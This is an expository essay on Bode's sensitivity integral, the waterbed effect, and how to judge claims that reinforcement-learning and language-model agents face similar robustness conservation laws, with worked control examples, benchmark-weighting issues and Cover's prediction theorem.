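# When a robustness tradeoff is a conservation law for reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

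## Bode's integral and the waterbed effect

Bode's integral is a theorem of control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system by measuring what it does and correcting it. A feedback controller can reduce the effect of some disturbances (outside influences that push a system off course), such as slow drifts. But the theorem fixes a total over all frequencies, so reducing the effect at some frequencies increases it at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect because pressing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise somewhere else. The limit applies to every controller that meets the theorem's conditions.

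People often make similar claims about AI agents, meaning systems that choose actions based on what they have observed so far. They argue that making an agent more robust to one kind of problem must make it more fragile to another. Some of these claims rest on theorems, some on measurements, and some on little more than the analogy with Bode. They are easier to judge with a fairly good understanding of Bode's result, including the parts that have no obvious counterpart in a learning system.

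### The loop and its sensitivity

A feedback loop has two parts, a plant and a controller. The designer chooses the controller but must take the plant, such as an aircraft, a furnace or a vat of chemicals, as given. The controller measures the plant's output, computes a correction and applies it, and the next measurement reflects the plant's response.

Take a plant whose deviation from its target doubles at every time step if nothing intervenes. Write x for the deviation, u for the correction and d for the disturbance:

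x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x(t) + d(t)

u(t) = −k·y(t)

The output y is the plant's own deviation plus the disturbance. The controller applies a correction proportional to y, and the designer chooses only the constant of proportionality, k.

Engineers test such a loop with disturbances that oscillate at a fixed frequency ω. The frequency ranges from 0, a constant push, to π, a push that reverses at every step, which is the fastest oscillation possible in discrete time. The sensitivity at a given frequency, written |S|, is the size of the resulting oscillation in y divided by the size of the oscillation in d. Feedback shrinks the disturbance when |S| is below 1 and enlarges it when |S| is above 1.

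The formula is S = 1/(1+L), where the loop gain L is the factor by which one trip through the controller and plant multiplies a signal. To find L, let the complex number z stand for a shift of one step forward in time. The plant equation becomes z·x = 2x + u, so x = u/(z−2) and L = k/(z−2). Setting z = e^(iω), a point on the unit circle, gives the gain at frequency ω. The loop has a pole at z = 2, where L becomes infinite. A pole outside the unit circle corresponds to an unstable mode, a deviation that, when left alone, grows at each step by a factor equal to the pole's magnitude.

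Substituting L gives S = (z−2)/(z−2+k). Its pole is at 2−k, which is the growth factor once the loop is closed. The loop is stable only if this pole lies inside the unit circle, which requires 1 < k < 3. Here are three choices of k.

| Gain k | Sensitivity to a constant push | Sensitivity halfway up the range | Sensitivity to a push that reverses each step | Average of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
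| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ln 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 3 | ln 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 6 | ln 2 |

The middle row is easy to check by hand. With k = 2, the correction cancels the doubling, which leaves y(t) = d(t) − 2d(t−1). A constant push of 1 comes out as −1, which is the same size, and a push that alternates between 1 and −1 comes out three times as large.

Raising k from 1.5 to 2.5 cuts the response to a constant push by two thirds and triples the response to an alternating one. Even at k = 2.5, the sensitivity is below 1 only over the lowest 23 percent of the frequency range. The average of ln|S| over frequency stays at about 0.69.

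### The integral in discrete and continuous time

Bode's integral for loops that run in steps is the general form of that last column:

(1/π) ∫ ln|S(e^(iω))| dω, from 0 to π, = the sum of ln|p| over the loop's unstable poles p

If the loop has no unstable poles, the sum is zero, so attenuation and amplification cancel exactly. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, prove this for loops that are linear (doubling the disturbance doubles the response), time-invariant (the same rule applies at every step) and stable once closed. They also require L to be "strictly proper", which here means a correction takes at least one step to reach the output.

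*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives a shorter proof that needs only algebra and one standard integral. It writes S as a ratio of products of terms like z − a. The average of ln|z − a| around the unit circle is ln|a| when a lies outside the circle and 0 when a lies inside. In the example, the numerator z − 2 therefore contributes ln 2 whatever the controller does, and the denominator contributes nothing for any k that stabilises the loop. The paper states its theorem for "proper" loops, but the algebra needs strictly proper ones. It also works through a magnetic levitation system with an unstable pole at 1.2214, where the average of ln|S| is 0.2, the natural logarithm of 1.2214.

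In continuous time a variable s takes over from z, and an unstable pole is one with a positive real part, corresponding to growth like e^(pt). The integral then reads:

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω, from 0 to infinity, = π times the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles

This version requires the loop's gain to fall off at least as fast as 1/s² at high frequency. If the gain falls off more slowly, the loop can reduce log sensitivity at some frequencies without a matching increase at others.

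In both forms, the sum runs over the unstable poles of the whole loop, including any that the controller adds. An unstable controller therefore increases the total, and no stabilising controller can reduce it below the amount set by the plant's own unstable poles.

The tradeoff is stricter in discrete time than in continuous time. In discrete time the frequency range is finite, so if the controller reduces sensitivity in one part of the range, sensitivity must rise in the rest. Seron and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the peak. For a loop with a single unstable pole at 2, holding the sensitivity to one half or less over the lower half of the range forces a peak of at least 8 in the upper half. For a loop with no unstable poles, the same requirement forces a peak of at least 2. In continuous time the range has no upper end, so in theory a designer could spread the increase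 thinly over a very wide band of high frequencies. Whether this works in practice depends on the hardware, which Gunter Stein's argument addresses later.

### Why no controller can change the total

The algebra confirms the total, but the reason for it is analyticity. A function of a complex variable is analytic in a region if it has a derivative at every point there. In the MIT lecture notes *The Waterbed Effect*, Megretski (2004) calls stable transfer functions "redundant" in their values because the behavior of such a function near one point determines it everywhere else. S is analytic outside the unit circle because all the poles of a stable closed loop lie inside.

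Suppose first that S is never zero outside the unit circle. Then ln|S| behaves there like the temperature of a round metal plate that has reached a steady state, where the temperature at the centre equals the average around the rim. Here the rim is the unit circle, which represents the whole range of frequencies, and the centre is the point at infinity. So the average of ln|S| over frequency equals ln|S| at infinity.

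The value of S at infinity is the loop's response in the step when a disturbance arrives, before any correction can reach the output. In that step y equals d, so S at infinity is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A designer can redistribute log |S| across frequencies but cannot change its value at infinity.

An unstable pole breaks the assumption that S is never zero. At z = 2 the gain L is infinite, so S is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. In the plate picture, this is a point of unlimited cold, and the rim must be warmer on average to keep the centre at zero. To find how much warmer, we can divide S by (z−2)/(1−2z), which has the same zero at 2 and has size 1 everywhere on the unit circle. This removes the zero without changing the size of S at any frequency. At infinity, S is 1 and the factor has size 1/2, so the quotient has size 2. The average of ln|S| is therefore ln 2, which does not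 depend on the gain k.

The derivation of Bode's integral relies on the loop being stable and unable to respond to a disturbance before it happens. Less obviously, it also relies on linearity and time-invariance, which guarantee that a single function S describes the loop's response to every disturbance.

### From amplifiers to aircraft

Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories published the result in 1945, in a book about feedback amplifiers. He wrote that the average "regeneration and degeneration" over the whole spectrum is zero, as quoted in Mohtadi (1990), *Bode's integral theorem for discrete-time systems*. Isaac Horowitz applied the idea to control systems in 1963 and tried to extend it to unstable plants, but his formula was missing a term. Freudenberg and Looze (1985) gave the correct version for unstable loops in *Right half plane poles and zeros and design tradeoffs in feedback systems*,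 and Mohtadi then worked out the discrete-time counterpart. According to Seron and colleagues, the name "waterbed" originally referred to a 1984 result by Francis and Zames about sensitivity peaks in plants that initially respond in the wrong direction, though writers now use it for the integral as well.

The reading of the theorem as a conservation law comes mostly from Gunter Stein, a Honeywell engineer who also taught at MIT. In *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) proposes calling the conserved quantity "dirt". He compares the control designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it, so every ditch leaves a mound somewhere.

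Stein also answers the objection that in continuous time the added sensitivity can be spread over so wide a band that it becomes negligible. Spreading it that thinly requires the loop to follow a precise shape across the whole band. Physical systems do not behave that predictably above a certain frequency, because structures bend, actuators lag and computers sample at limited rates. Stein calls the usable range the available bandwidth. It is always finite, and the hardware sets it before anyone designs a controller. In practice, then, the continuous-time designer also has to fit the added sensitivity into a finite range.

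Balancing a stick on the hand shows how large the penalty can get. A stick of length ℓ has an unstable pole at √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein puts the available bandwidth of a human at 10 to 15 radians per second. If the penalty is spread evenly over that range, the lowest achievable sensitivity is e^(πp/Ω), where p is the pole and Ω is the bandwidth. With Ω at 12 radians per second, this is about 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 4.5 for a 30-centimetre stick and 13 for a 10-centimetre stick. These values roughly match the experience that people can balance a broomstick but not a pencil.

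The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions it had an unstable pole at 6 radians per second, and its flexing fuselage and its computers' sampling rate limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein calculates from the integral alone that the sensitivity had to reach about 1.75 somewhere, which was too high to meet the usual military specification for stability margins. Several design teams using the modern methods of the day had looked for an acceptable controller, and none found one. The aircraft flew because it received a special exemption. This is strong evidence that a theorem of this kind limits real designs, because the calculation involved no design work and flight measurements came out close to it.

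### An agent as a controller

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward, using the same basic loop as control engineering. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, an agent receives some representation of its situation at each step and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and is in a new situation. Everything outside the agent is the environment. According to a footnote, engineers call the agent, environment and action the controller, plant and control signal, but the textbook uses the former terms because more readers understand them.

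Anything an agent cannot change at will counts as part of its environment, so the boundary between the two is not the machine's physical surface. A robot's motors usually belong to the environment, and so does the calculation of its reward.

The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action, or into probabilities for the possible actions. The rule u = −k·y from the example is a very simple policy. A program that tried different values of k and kept the one that earned the most reward would be doing a crude form of reinforcement learning.

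Suppose the reward at each step is minus the square of y, which penalizes large deviations. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a stated alternative, here the best of the three gains in the table. Once the loop has settled under a constant push of size 1, k = 2.5 is the best of the three and has no regret, while k = 1.5 has a regret of about 3.6 per step. Under an alternating push the order reverses, and k = 2.5 loses 32 per step compared with k = 1.5.

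Distribution shift means that the situations an agent meets in use differ from those in training, in kind or in how often they occur. A learner trained only on slow disturbances would have good reason to settle on k = 2.5. If it is then moved somewhere with fast disturbances, its deviations grow ninefold, although neither the plant nor the policy has changed.

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called a harness, carries out the actions its text requests and feeds the results back in. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. It is a feedback controller because it measures a deviation and acts to reduce it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, formalize an agent as a discrete-time loop. The state is the model's context window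 plus any stored memory. The model draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the part of the state the harness shows it, and the harness then updates the state with the action and the resulting observation.

Unlike the textbook, they treat the harness as the controller and the model as a policy that the harness governs, because only the harness carries information from one step to the next. As evidence of how much the harness matters, they report that changing it while keeping the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, moved the score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro from 45.9 to 55.4 percent. For questions about limits, it seems cleaner to count the model and harness together as the policy, and hence as the controller. A designer can alter both, and a limit that a change of harness could remove is not a limit on agents. The plant is then whatever the designer must take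 as given, such as the code repository, the website or the user.

Other work divides the controller from the plant differently. In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), language models are the controller and a physical greenhouse testbed is the plant, a conventional one whose measurements vary over time. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes research that treats the language model as the plant, a dynamical system whose outputs an external controller monitors and corrects. A statement like "the controller cannot avoid this tradeoff" therefore means something different in each setting, and it is hard to assess until its author says which part is fixed.

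The greenhouse is the setting closest to Bode's. Its temperature can swing at a measurable frequency, and a controller that reacts in a fixed, roughly proportional way has a sensitivity function that one could plot. A coding agent has no obvious equivalent, since a failing test does not oscillate and an error message twice as long does not call for an edit twice as large. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines agency as authority over the control architecture, including the controller's parameters, goals, tools and structure. An agent with that authority can also rewrite its own rule partway through a task, and a loop whose rule keeps changing has no single sensitivity function to use in Bode's integral.

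## What to demand of a claimed law

Bode's integral does not cover an agent that can rewrite its own rule, so anyone who claims that such an agent faces the same kind of limit has to supply a replacement for each part of the theorem. Six questions help to check whether they have, and their order matters because the later ones usually make no sense until the earlier ones have answers.

### Six questions, in order

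1. What quantity does the controller trade? In Bode's integral it is ln|S|, the logarithm of the sensitivity.
2. Over what axis do the amounts add up? Bode's axis is frequency, with every frequency counted equally.
3. What stays fixed while the designer tries different controllers? For Bode this is the plant, including its unstable poles, its sensors and its delay.
4. Which controllers does the claim cover? Bode's integral covers every linear, time-invariant controller that stabilises the loop.
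5. Is the result an equation or an inequality? Bode's is an equation.
6. Is it binding, meaning that it costs something in the cases that matter and not only on paper? For Bode's integral this depends on the disturbances and the hardware.

It matters which quantity a law conserves. For the plant whose deviation doubles at every step, gains of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 all give the same average of ln|S|. But if the disturbance is white noise, which contains all frequencies equally, the three loops multiply its variance by 4, 5 and 9.3. A designer who wants to keep the average squared output low faces no tradeoff among these gains, because the lowest is the best. Bode's integral holds in all three loops, but it conserves a quantity this designer is not trying to reduce. A claim about agents can fail in the same way if it proves a limit on one score and its readers care about another.

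The axis of the tradeoff must be fixed before anyone picks a controller. Frequency qualifies because its range is the same for every design. A list of test environments that someone drew up after seeing where an agent failed is not a valid axis, since a critic can always find a bad result to set against a good one.

The conditions a law holds fixed are often less obvious than they look. Seron and colleagues describe a pendulum balanced upright on a cart, where the only sensor measures the cart's position. Any method of estimating the pendulum's angle from that sensor can turn an input error of 1 percent into an angle error of about 50 percent. This limit comes from the pendulum together with its position sensor, so a better estimator cannot remove it, but an engineer who measures the angle directly no longer faces it.

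The set of controllers that a theorem covers can also hide an assumption. In statistics, the Cramér–Rao inequality sets a minimum on the expected squared error of any unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average whatever the true value. An estimator that ignores the data and always answers 5 beats this minimum when the true value is 5. The inequality holds only because it is restricted to unbiased estimators, which excludes estimators like this one. That exclusion seems harmless here, but a theorem about agents might exclude policies that people would want to use.

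### Four grades of claim

The answers sort claims into four grades, which need different kinds of evidence.

A conservation law is an equation that fixes a total no admissible controller can change. Claiming one requires proving the equation and showing that the total depends only on what the designer cannot choose. Strictly, Bode's integral meets this standard only when the controller must be stable, because an unstable controller raises the total.

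A universal bound is an inequality that every admissible controller obeys, so its proof must cover all of them, including those nobody has thought of yet. The bound is much more informative if some controller reaches it, because otherwise the real limit could be considerably stricter. For example, when control of a noisy system stops, its entropy, a measure of uncertainty about its state, starts to rise. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, 2026) shows that a controller must acquire information at least as fast as the entropy would rise without control. For a broad class of systems, the paper also derives a control rule that needs only this minimum. The rule reverses, in a probabilistic sense, what the system would have done on its own.

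A class-bound tradeoff is proved for a single family of methods, and a method outside the family may escape it. Claiming one requires a proof for the family and a clear statement of where the family ends. One example concerns the gain margin, the factor by which a loop's gain can drift from its designed value before the loop becomes unstable. The doubling plant with a designed gain of k = 2.5 becomes unstable when k reaches 3, so it tolerates an increase of only 20 percent.

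If a plant has both an unstable pole and a zero outside the unit circle (a growth rate at which the plant passes no signal), there is a limit on the gain margin that any linear, time-invariant controller can achieve. *Robust Control of Linear Time-Invariant Plants Using Periodic Compensation* (Khargonekar, Poolla and Tannenbaum, 1985) shows that controllers whose rule changes periodically can exceed this limit. If the plant responds within the same step and its unstable poles are all different, such controllers can achieve any gain margin, and alternating between two rules is nearly always enough. For plants with a delay, periodic control often improves the margin considerably.

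The method treats two steps of the plant as one larger step with two inputs and two outputs. The troublesome zero usually disappears in this description. For example, a zero at 3 would remain only if the plant also happened to have one at −3.

The same paper has a second result, about weighted sensitivity, which is the worst amplification after weighting each frequency by its importance. No time-varying controller, periodic or otherwise, improves on the best weighted sensitivity that a time-invariant one can achieve. This is surprising because the two problems are mathematically equivalent among time-invariant controllers, yet allowing time-varying ones removed only the first limit. It therefore seems unsafe to guess whether a limit will still hold for a larger class of controllers. Reinforcement learning also has a tradeoff that held for many algorithms until one avoided it.

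An observed tradeoff has appeared in the systems measured so far but has not been proved. The evidence for it is stronger when people have tried hard to beat it in different ways. The X-29 was at first a case of an observed tradeoff, because several design teams had failed to find a controller that met the specification. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) quotes Stein recalling that the teams argued for years about what one or another of them was doing wrong. Their failures were evidence of a limit, but the teams all relied on similar modern design tools, so a weakness in those tools could also have caused the failures. A calculation that did not depend on the tools was needed to distinguish the two explanations.

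### Taking away Bode's premises

Dropping the premises of Bode's integral one at a time shows what each contributes.

Suppose first that the plant is stable, the loop gain is a constant 9, and there is no delay, so the correction reaches the output in the same step as the disturbance. Then S = 1/(1+9) = 0.1 at every frequency, and every disturbance shrinks tenfold.

The averaging argument behind the integral still works in this case, but it gives a more general equation. The average of ln|S| equals the value of ln|S| at infinity plus the contribution of the unstable poles. With a delay, S at infinity is always 1. Without a delay, the designer chooses S at infinity, here 0.1, and this choice changes the average.

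With a single step of delay restored, a gain of 9 makes the deviation grow ninefold at every step, and only gains below 1 keep the loop stable. A gain of 0.9 gives a sensitivity of 0.53 to a constant push and 10 to a push that reverses each step, and the average of ln|S| is 0 again. Agents usually meet the premise of a one-step delay, because in the standard picture of reinforcement learning the result of an action arrives one step later.

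Stability is just as necessary. If the controller of the doubling plant does nothing (k = 0), the formula for S gives 1 at every frequency. The average of ln|S| is then 0, which looks better than the ln 2 that Bode's integral requires. But the plant's deviation doubles at every step, so the loop never settles, and sensitivity only describes how a loop responds once it has settled.

In continuous time, the loop's gain has to fall off at least as fast as 1/s². The loop L = K/(s+1), with K positive, falls off more slowly. Its sensitivity satisfies

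|S(iω)|² = (1 + ω²) / ((1+K)² + ω²)

This is below 1 at every frequency, so the loop never amplifies anything. A correction can reinforce an oscillating disturbance only if it lags by more than a quarter of a cycle, and in this loop the lag approaches a quarter of a cycle at high frequencies but never reaches it. Seron and colleagues, who use this example, give the integral as −K, but their general formula makes it −πK/2.

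Bode's integral also assumes that the controller has no preview of the disturbance. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) shows that a preview loosens the limit by at most the rate at which the preview carries information.

A nonlinear or time-varying controller has no S of this kind. Martins and colleagues instead use the entropy rate, which measures how unpredictable a signal is at each step. They prove that no causal controller without preview can make the error's entropy rate lower than the disturbance's. This result is an inequality, so it is a universal bound and not a conservation law.

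### When a true law costs little

The loop L = K/(s+1) also shows how a law can hold exactly and hardly matter. With K = 9, the sensitivity to a constant push is 0.1 and the integral is about −14. Now add an actuator with a lag of a hundredth of a second:

L = 9 / ((s+1)(0.01s+1))

The gain now falls off as 1/s², so Bode's integral applies and the total is exactly 0. Sensitivity is still 0.1 for a constant push and stays below 1 up to about 23 radians per second. In exchange for this tenfold reduction in slow disturbances, the controller amplifies fast ones by at most about 6 percent.

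Stein's available bandwidth is meant to close this loophole. The amplification in the example spreads over several hundred radians per second, far beyond the 40 or so available on the X-29. Above the available bandwidth, the designer can do little more than make sure the gain falls quickly.

Seron and colleagues show that if the loop gain at every frequency ω above some ω_c is at most 0.45(ω_c/ω)², then the area under ln|S| above ω_c is at most 0.675ω_c. Any amplification beyond that must occur below ω_c, where it is much harder to spread over enough frequencies to keep it small.

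How firmly the hardware fixes the available bandwidth is a separate question. Grauer, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, reworked the X-29 calculation using detailed models of the aircraft and concluded that neither of Stein's causes explained the limit of 40 radians per second. According to Grauer, the fuselage did not start to flex until about 70 radians per second, and the computers' sampling rate was adequate. The main obstacle was an actuator that began to lag at about 20 radians per second.

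In one of the aircraft's backup control modes, Grauer estimated the available bandwidth at about 25 radians per second for the basic loop. Including the sensor and the filters for structural vibration lowered it to about 16, and then adding lead compensation, a filter that partly makes up for lags elsewhere in the loop, raised it to about 40. The figure of 40 was therefore reasonable, but it depended on the control law as well as the hardware. Bode's integral was 3.0517π in all three versions.

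This weakens the X-29 argument somewhat. The integral still holds, but the claim that no controller could bring the peak below about 1.75 also depends on the available bandwidth being fixed, and the designer partly chooses that bandwidth. In Stein's formula, reducing the bandwidth from 40 to 25 raises the smallest possible peak to about 2.4.

Grauer then tried the method on the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft. A bandwidth estimated from the hardware alone made the aircraft look more robust than the detailed models did. Grauer concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set accurate design limits.

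For some plants, spreading the amplification thinly would not work even with perfect hardware. A plant that initially responds in the wrong direction has a zero at some positive value q. Seron and colleagues show that its sensitivity must satisfy a second integral, in which each frequency ω has the weight q/(q²+ω²). The weights are small well above q, so those frequencies can contribute very little to the total. Holding the sensitivity to one tenth at all frequencies up to q forces a peak of at least 10, however much bandwidth is available. The weights along the axis can determine whether a law is binding, which is one reason to ask about the axis early.

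A law may also worsen performance only slightly because the disturbances occupy only a few frequencies. This holds even in discrete time, where the tradeoff is stricter. If a loop with no unstable poles reduces the sensitivity to one hundredth over just 1 percent of the frequency range, Bode's integral requires a peak sensitivity of only about 1.05.

When the designer knows the exact frequency, the controller can cancel the disturbance there completely. Take a plant that simply adds the correction to the disturbance. At each step, the controller lowers its next correction by a tenth of the current output. This gives

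S = (z−1)/(z−0.9)

A constant push corresponds to z = 1, where S is 0, so the push eventually disappears from the output. The sensitivity at other frequencies never exceeds 1.053, and the average of ln|S| is 0, as Bode's integral requires. A controller can do the same for an oscillation at any other known frequency.

The controller still has drawbacks that the peak does not show. It takes 22 steps to shrink the push to a tenth of its size. If the push is a slow oscillation, about 3 percent of the way up the frequency range, the controller removes only about a quarter of it. This kind of cancellation therefore depends on assuming the right class of disturbance.

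Amplification usually matters even at frequencies where no disturbance occurs, because the peak of |S| also reflects how close the loop is to instability. If the peak is M, the loop is only guaranteed to tolerate an increase in gain by a factor of M/(M−1). For the doubling plant with k = 2.5, M is 6 and the factor is 1.2, which is the 20 percent margin found earlier. This controller reduces constant pushes by a third, which might satisfy a designer who expects no other disturbances, but a 20 percent error in the designer's estimate of the gain would make the loop unstable. Judging whether a law is binding therefore requires knowing how wrong the plant model could be, as well as which disturbances to expect.

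### A fact about one design method

Poor robustness can look like a law when it comes from a method that is optimal in some other sense. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, for example, assumes a linear plant with normally distributed noise, estimates the plant's state from imperfect measurements, and picks the controller that minimises the expected squared deviation plus a penalty on control effort. A simpler version, in which the controller can measure the whole state directly, guarantees a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two. Engineers wanted to know whether LQG controllers have any such guarantee.

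A counterexample published in 1978 showed that they do not. The plant has two unstable poles, both at 1, and a single input and output. The designer chooses a weight q on deviations and assumes a noise intensity σ. The resulting loop can be stable only if the true gain is less than 1 + 1/(fd) times the assumed one, where

f = 2 + √(4+q) and d = 2 + √(4+σ)

Since q and σ are positive, f and d are both above 4, and the loop never tolerates an increase of more than 6.25 percent. This margin shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow, and is less than 1 percent when both are 60.

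Other controllers do far better on the same plant, so this is not a tradeoff between optimality and robustness that anyone controlling it must face. A PID controller, the standard type in industry, combines the current deviation, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A suitably tuned one keeps this plant stable at any gain above a third of the designed value. Even within LQG, the designer can restore most of the margin by assuming that the noise enters only at the plant's input and is much larger than it really is.

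The 1978 result therefore shows only that the LQG method does not guarantee good margins, so engineers have to check each design. Many LQG controllers do have good margins, so the result is not even a class-bound tradeoff, and it sets no limit on controllers in general. Evidence that one training algorithm produces fragile agents supports a similarly limited conclusion, at least until someone has tried other algorithms in the same environment.

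The plant's two poles set Bode's integral to 2π for both the LQG and PID loops. But the LQG controller amplifies a constant push by a factor of more than 17, whatever the values of q and σ, while the PID controller eliminates it.

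## Choosing what takes the place of frequency

The LQG and PID loops amplify different frequencies by very different amounts, yet their totals are the same. The totals can be compared because both are taken over the same axis, frequency. Most of the things people use in place of frequency for AI agents do not provide a shared axis.

### What frequency does

If a disturbance oscillates at one frequency, every signal in a settled linear, time-invariant loop oscillates at that frequency too. The loop can change the oscillation's size and timing but not its frequency. The response to a mixture of frequencies is the sum of the responses to each one alone, so the loop treats every frequency separately. Nonlinear controllers lose this property. For example, a controller that squares its input turns an oscillation at ω into a constant output plus an oscillation at 2ω, because sin²(ωt) = (1 − cos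 2ωt)/2.

The controller also cannot relabel frequencies, because the clock defines them and the controller does not set the clock.

Finally, each frequency has a fixed weight in the total. If we count only the lower half of the range for the doubling plant, the average of ln|S| is no longer the same at every gain. It is 0.69, 0.38 and 0.07 at gains of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so the designer can lower it just by raising the gain. The conservation law holds only with the right weights, which the plant sets and the controller cannot change. They are unequal for plants that initially respond in the wrong direction.

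A good replacement for frequency would therefore have separate points, labels the designer cannot change, and weights that someone could justify before seeing any agent.

### Tasks, prompts and other candidates

Tasks are probably the most common choice, but learning one task often changes performance on another. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured this for languages in *ATLAS*, treating text prediction in each language as a separate task. They trained models on an even mix of two languages and counted the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one language alone. If the mixed model needs exactly twice as many, the second language has neither helped nor hurt.

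They measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with all the others. Whether one language helped another barely predicted the reverse, with a correlation of −0.11 between the two directions.

In these results, adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to make it worse at each one, but a designer can avoid this tradeoff by using a larger model and more text. According to the formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted to their data, covering four times as many languages at the same quality takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text. That is 32 percent less text per language, because training on one language improves performance on others. Using a larger controller does not avoid the tradeoff in Bode's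 integral, because the total stays the same.

Tasks do behave like frequencies for one simple learner, kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point by combining the values at its training points, using a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) define the learnability of a target function as its overlap with the function that the method learns. They prove that the learnabilities of any complete set of perpendicular target functions add up to the number of training samples, so changing the kernel only moves learnability from some functions to others. The total is lower if the method also penalises complicated fits.

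The proof relies on linearity, as Bode's does. With the training points fixed, the learned function depends linearly on the target, so orthogonal targets can replace sinusoids. In a small test with ten points on a circle, the total matched the number of samples exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks. The exact law therefore covers kernel regression but not networks that learn their own measure of similarity.

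An agent's harness can translate a prompt, correct its spelling or add instructions before the model reads it, so prompts are a less concrete alternative to tasks than they seem. If we count the harness as part of the controller, the controller can relabel the axis. Using prompts exactly as users typed them avoids this problem but doesn't settle how to weight them, because any request has thousands of paraphrases and nothing determines how many to include.

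Time scale is the closest analogue of frequency. But an agent partly sets its own pace, so a disturbance that lasts ten steps under one design might last three under another. Measuring in seconds removes this dependence on the design, but a disturbance on one time scale can still have effects on another. For example, if an agent reads one misleading sentence on a web page and stores it in memory, that brief disturbance can affect everything it does afterwards.

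Directions of input change fail for a different reason. Suppose a model's output is w·x, a weighted sum of the pixel values x in an image. The effects of changes in different directions then add, and the squared sensitivities over a full set of perpendicular directions sum to |w|². This total is not fixed, because the designer can make it as small as they like by choosing w. It also depends on the scale used for each pixel. Text has no obvious directions, and training determines the directions inside a model's representation of text.

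Kinds of failure are probably the weakest candidate. An agent that understands requests better can refuse fewer harmless ones and obey fewer harmful ones, so these two failures need not trade off. The list of failures is also arbitrary. An evaluator who splits "false statements" into wrong dates and invented sources doubles the weight of false statements without changing the agent.

### Weights for a list of tasks

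The same thing happens with tasks. Suppose agent A scores 90 on a coding test and 50 on a legal test, while agent B scores 60 and 76. A leads on average, by 70 to 68. If someone adds a second legal test that is nearly a copy of the first, B leads by about 71 to 63.

Many prominent test suites still use the plain average by default despite heavy criticism, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) observes that weighting tasks equally implicitly favours those with more headroom, since an agent can gain 40 points on a hard test but perhaps only 2 on one that is nearly solved.

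Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose weighting tasks so that near-copies share weight. The designer must choose a distance between tasks, and the weights must then satisfy conditions such as treating symmetrically placed tasks alike. Reasonable conditions can conflict. If a cluster of near-copies must also keep the total weight of the task it replaces, two almost identical tasks can end up with weights of 1/4 and 1/8. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore use a weaker condition, that adding a near-copy should hardly change the weights of distant tasks.

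Agents can be ranked without adding up their scores, but even a meaningful combined ranking would not support a conservation law, which needs amounts that add up. Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, shows that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of desirable conditions for every possible set of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for structure in benchmark results that would make a meaningful combined ranking possible.

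### Cover's theorem

A list of all possible sequences avoids these problems. Suppose a predictor guesses n bits one at a time, seeing each bit only after guessing it. It can use any rule, including one that learns or flips coins. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover showed that the expected number of mistakes, averaged over all 2^n sequences, is always n/2.

After any history, half of the possible sequences continue with a 1 and half with a 0. A predictor that guesses 1 with probability q is wrong with probability 1 − q if the next bit is a 1 and with probability q if it is a 0. These average to 1/2 whatever q is, so over n bits the predictor makes n/2 mistakes on average across all sequences.

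Here are the mistakes two predictors make when n = 2. "Repeat the last bit" guesses 1 first because it has no earlier bit to repeat.

| Sequence | Always guess 1 | Repeat the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Cover also asked which lists of mistake counts some predictor can produce. A list can have the right total and still be impossible. For example, no predictor makes 0 mistakes on 00 and 01 and 2 mistakes on 10 and 11. The sequences 00 and 01 start the same way, so a second guess that is right for one is wrong for the other.

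Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016), in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification*, call a list stable if changing one bit of a sequence never changes the number of mistakes by more than 1. They show that some predictor can achieve a stable list exactly when the list's average is n/2. But a list can be achievable without being stable. The predictor "repeat the last bit" makes 2 mistakes on 01 and none on 11, so its list is not stable.

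Some predictor achieves the list exactly when two conditions hold. The average number of mistakes over all sequences must be n/2. After any history, the average over sequences that continue with a 0 must also differ by at most 1 from the average over those that continue with a 1. The difference between these two averages determines what the predictor should guess, so the proof provides the algorithm.

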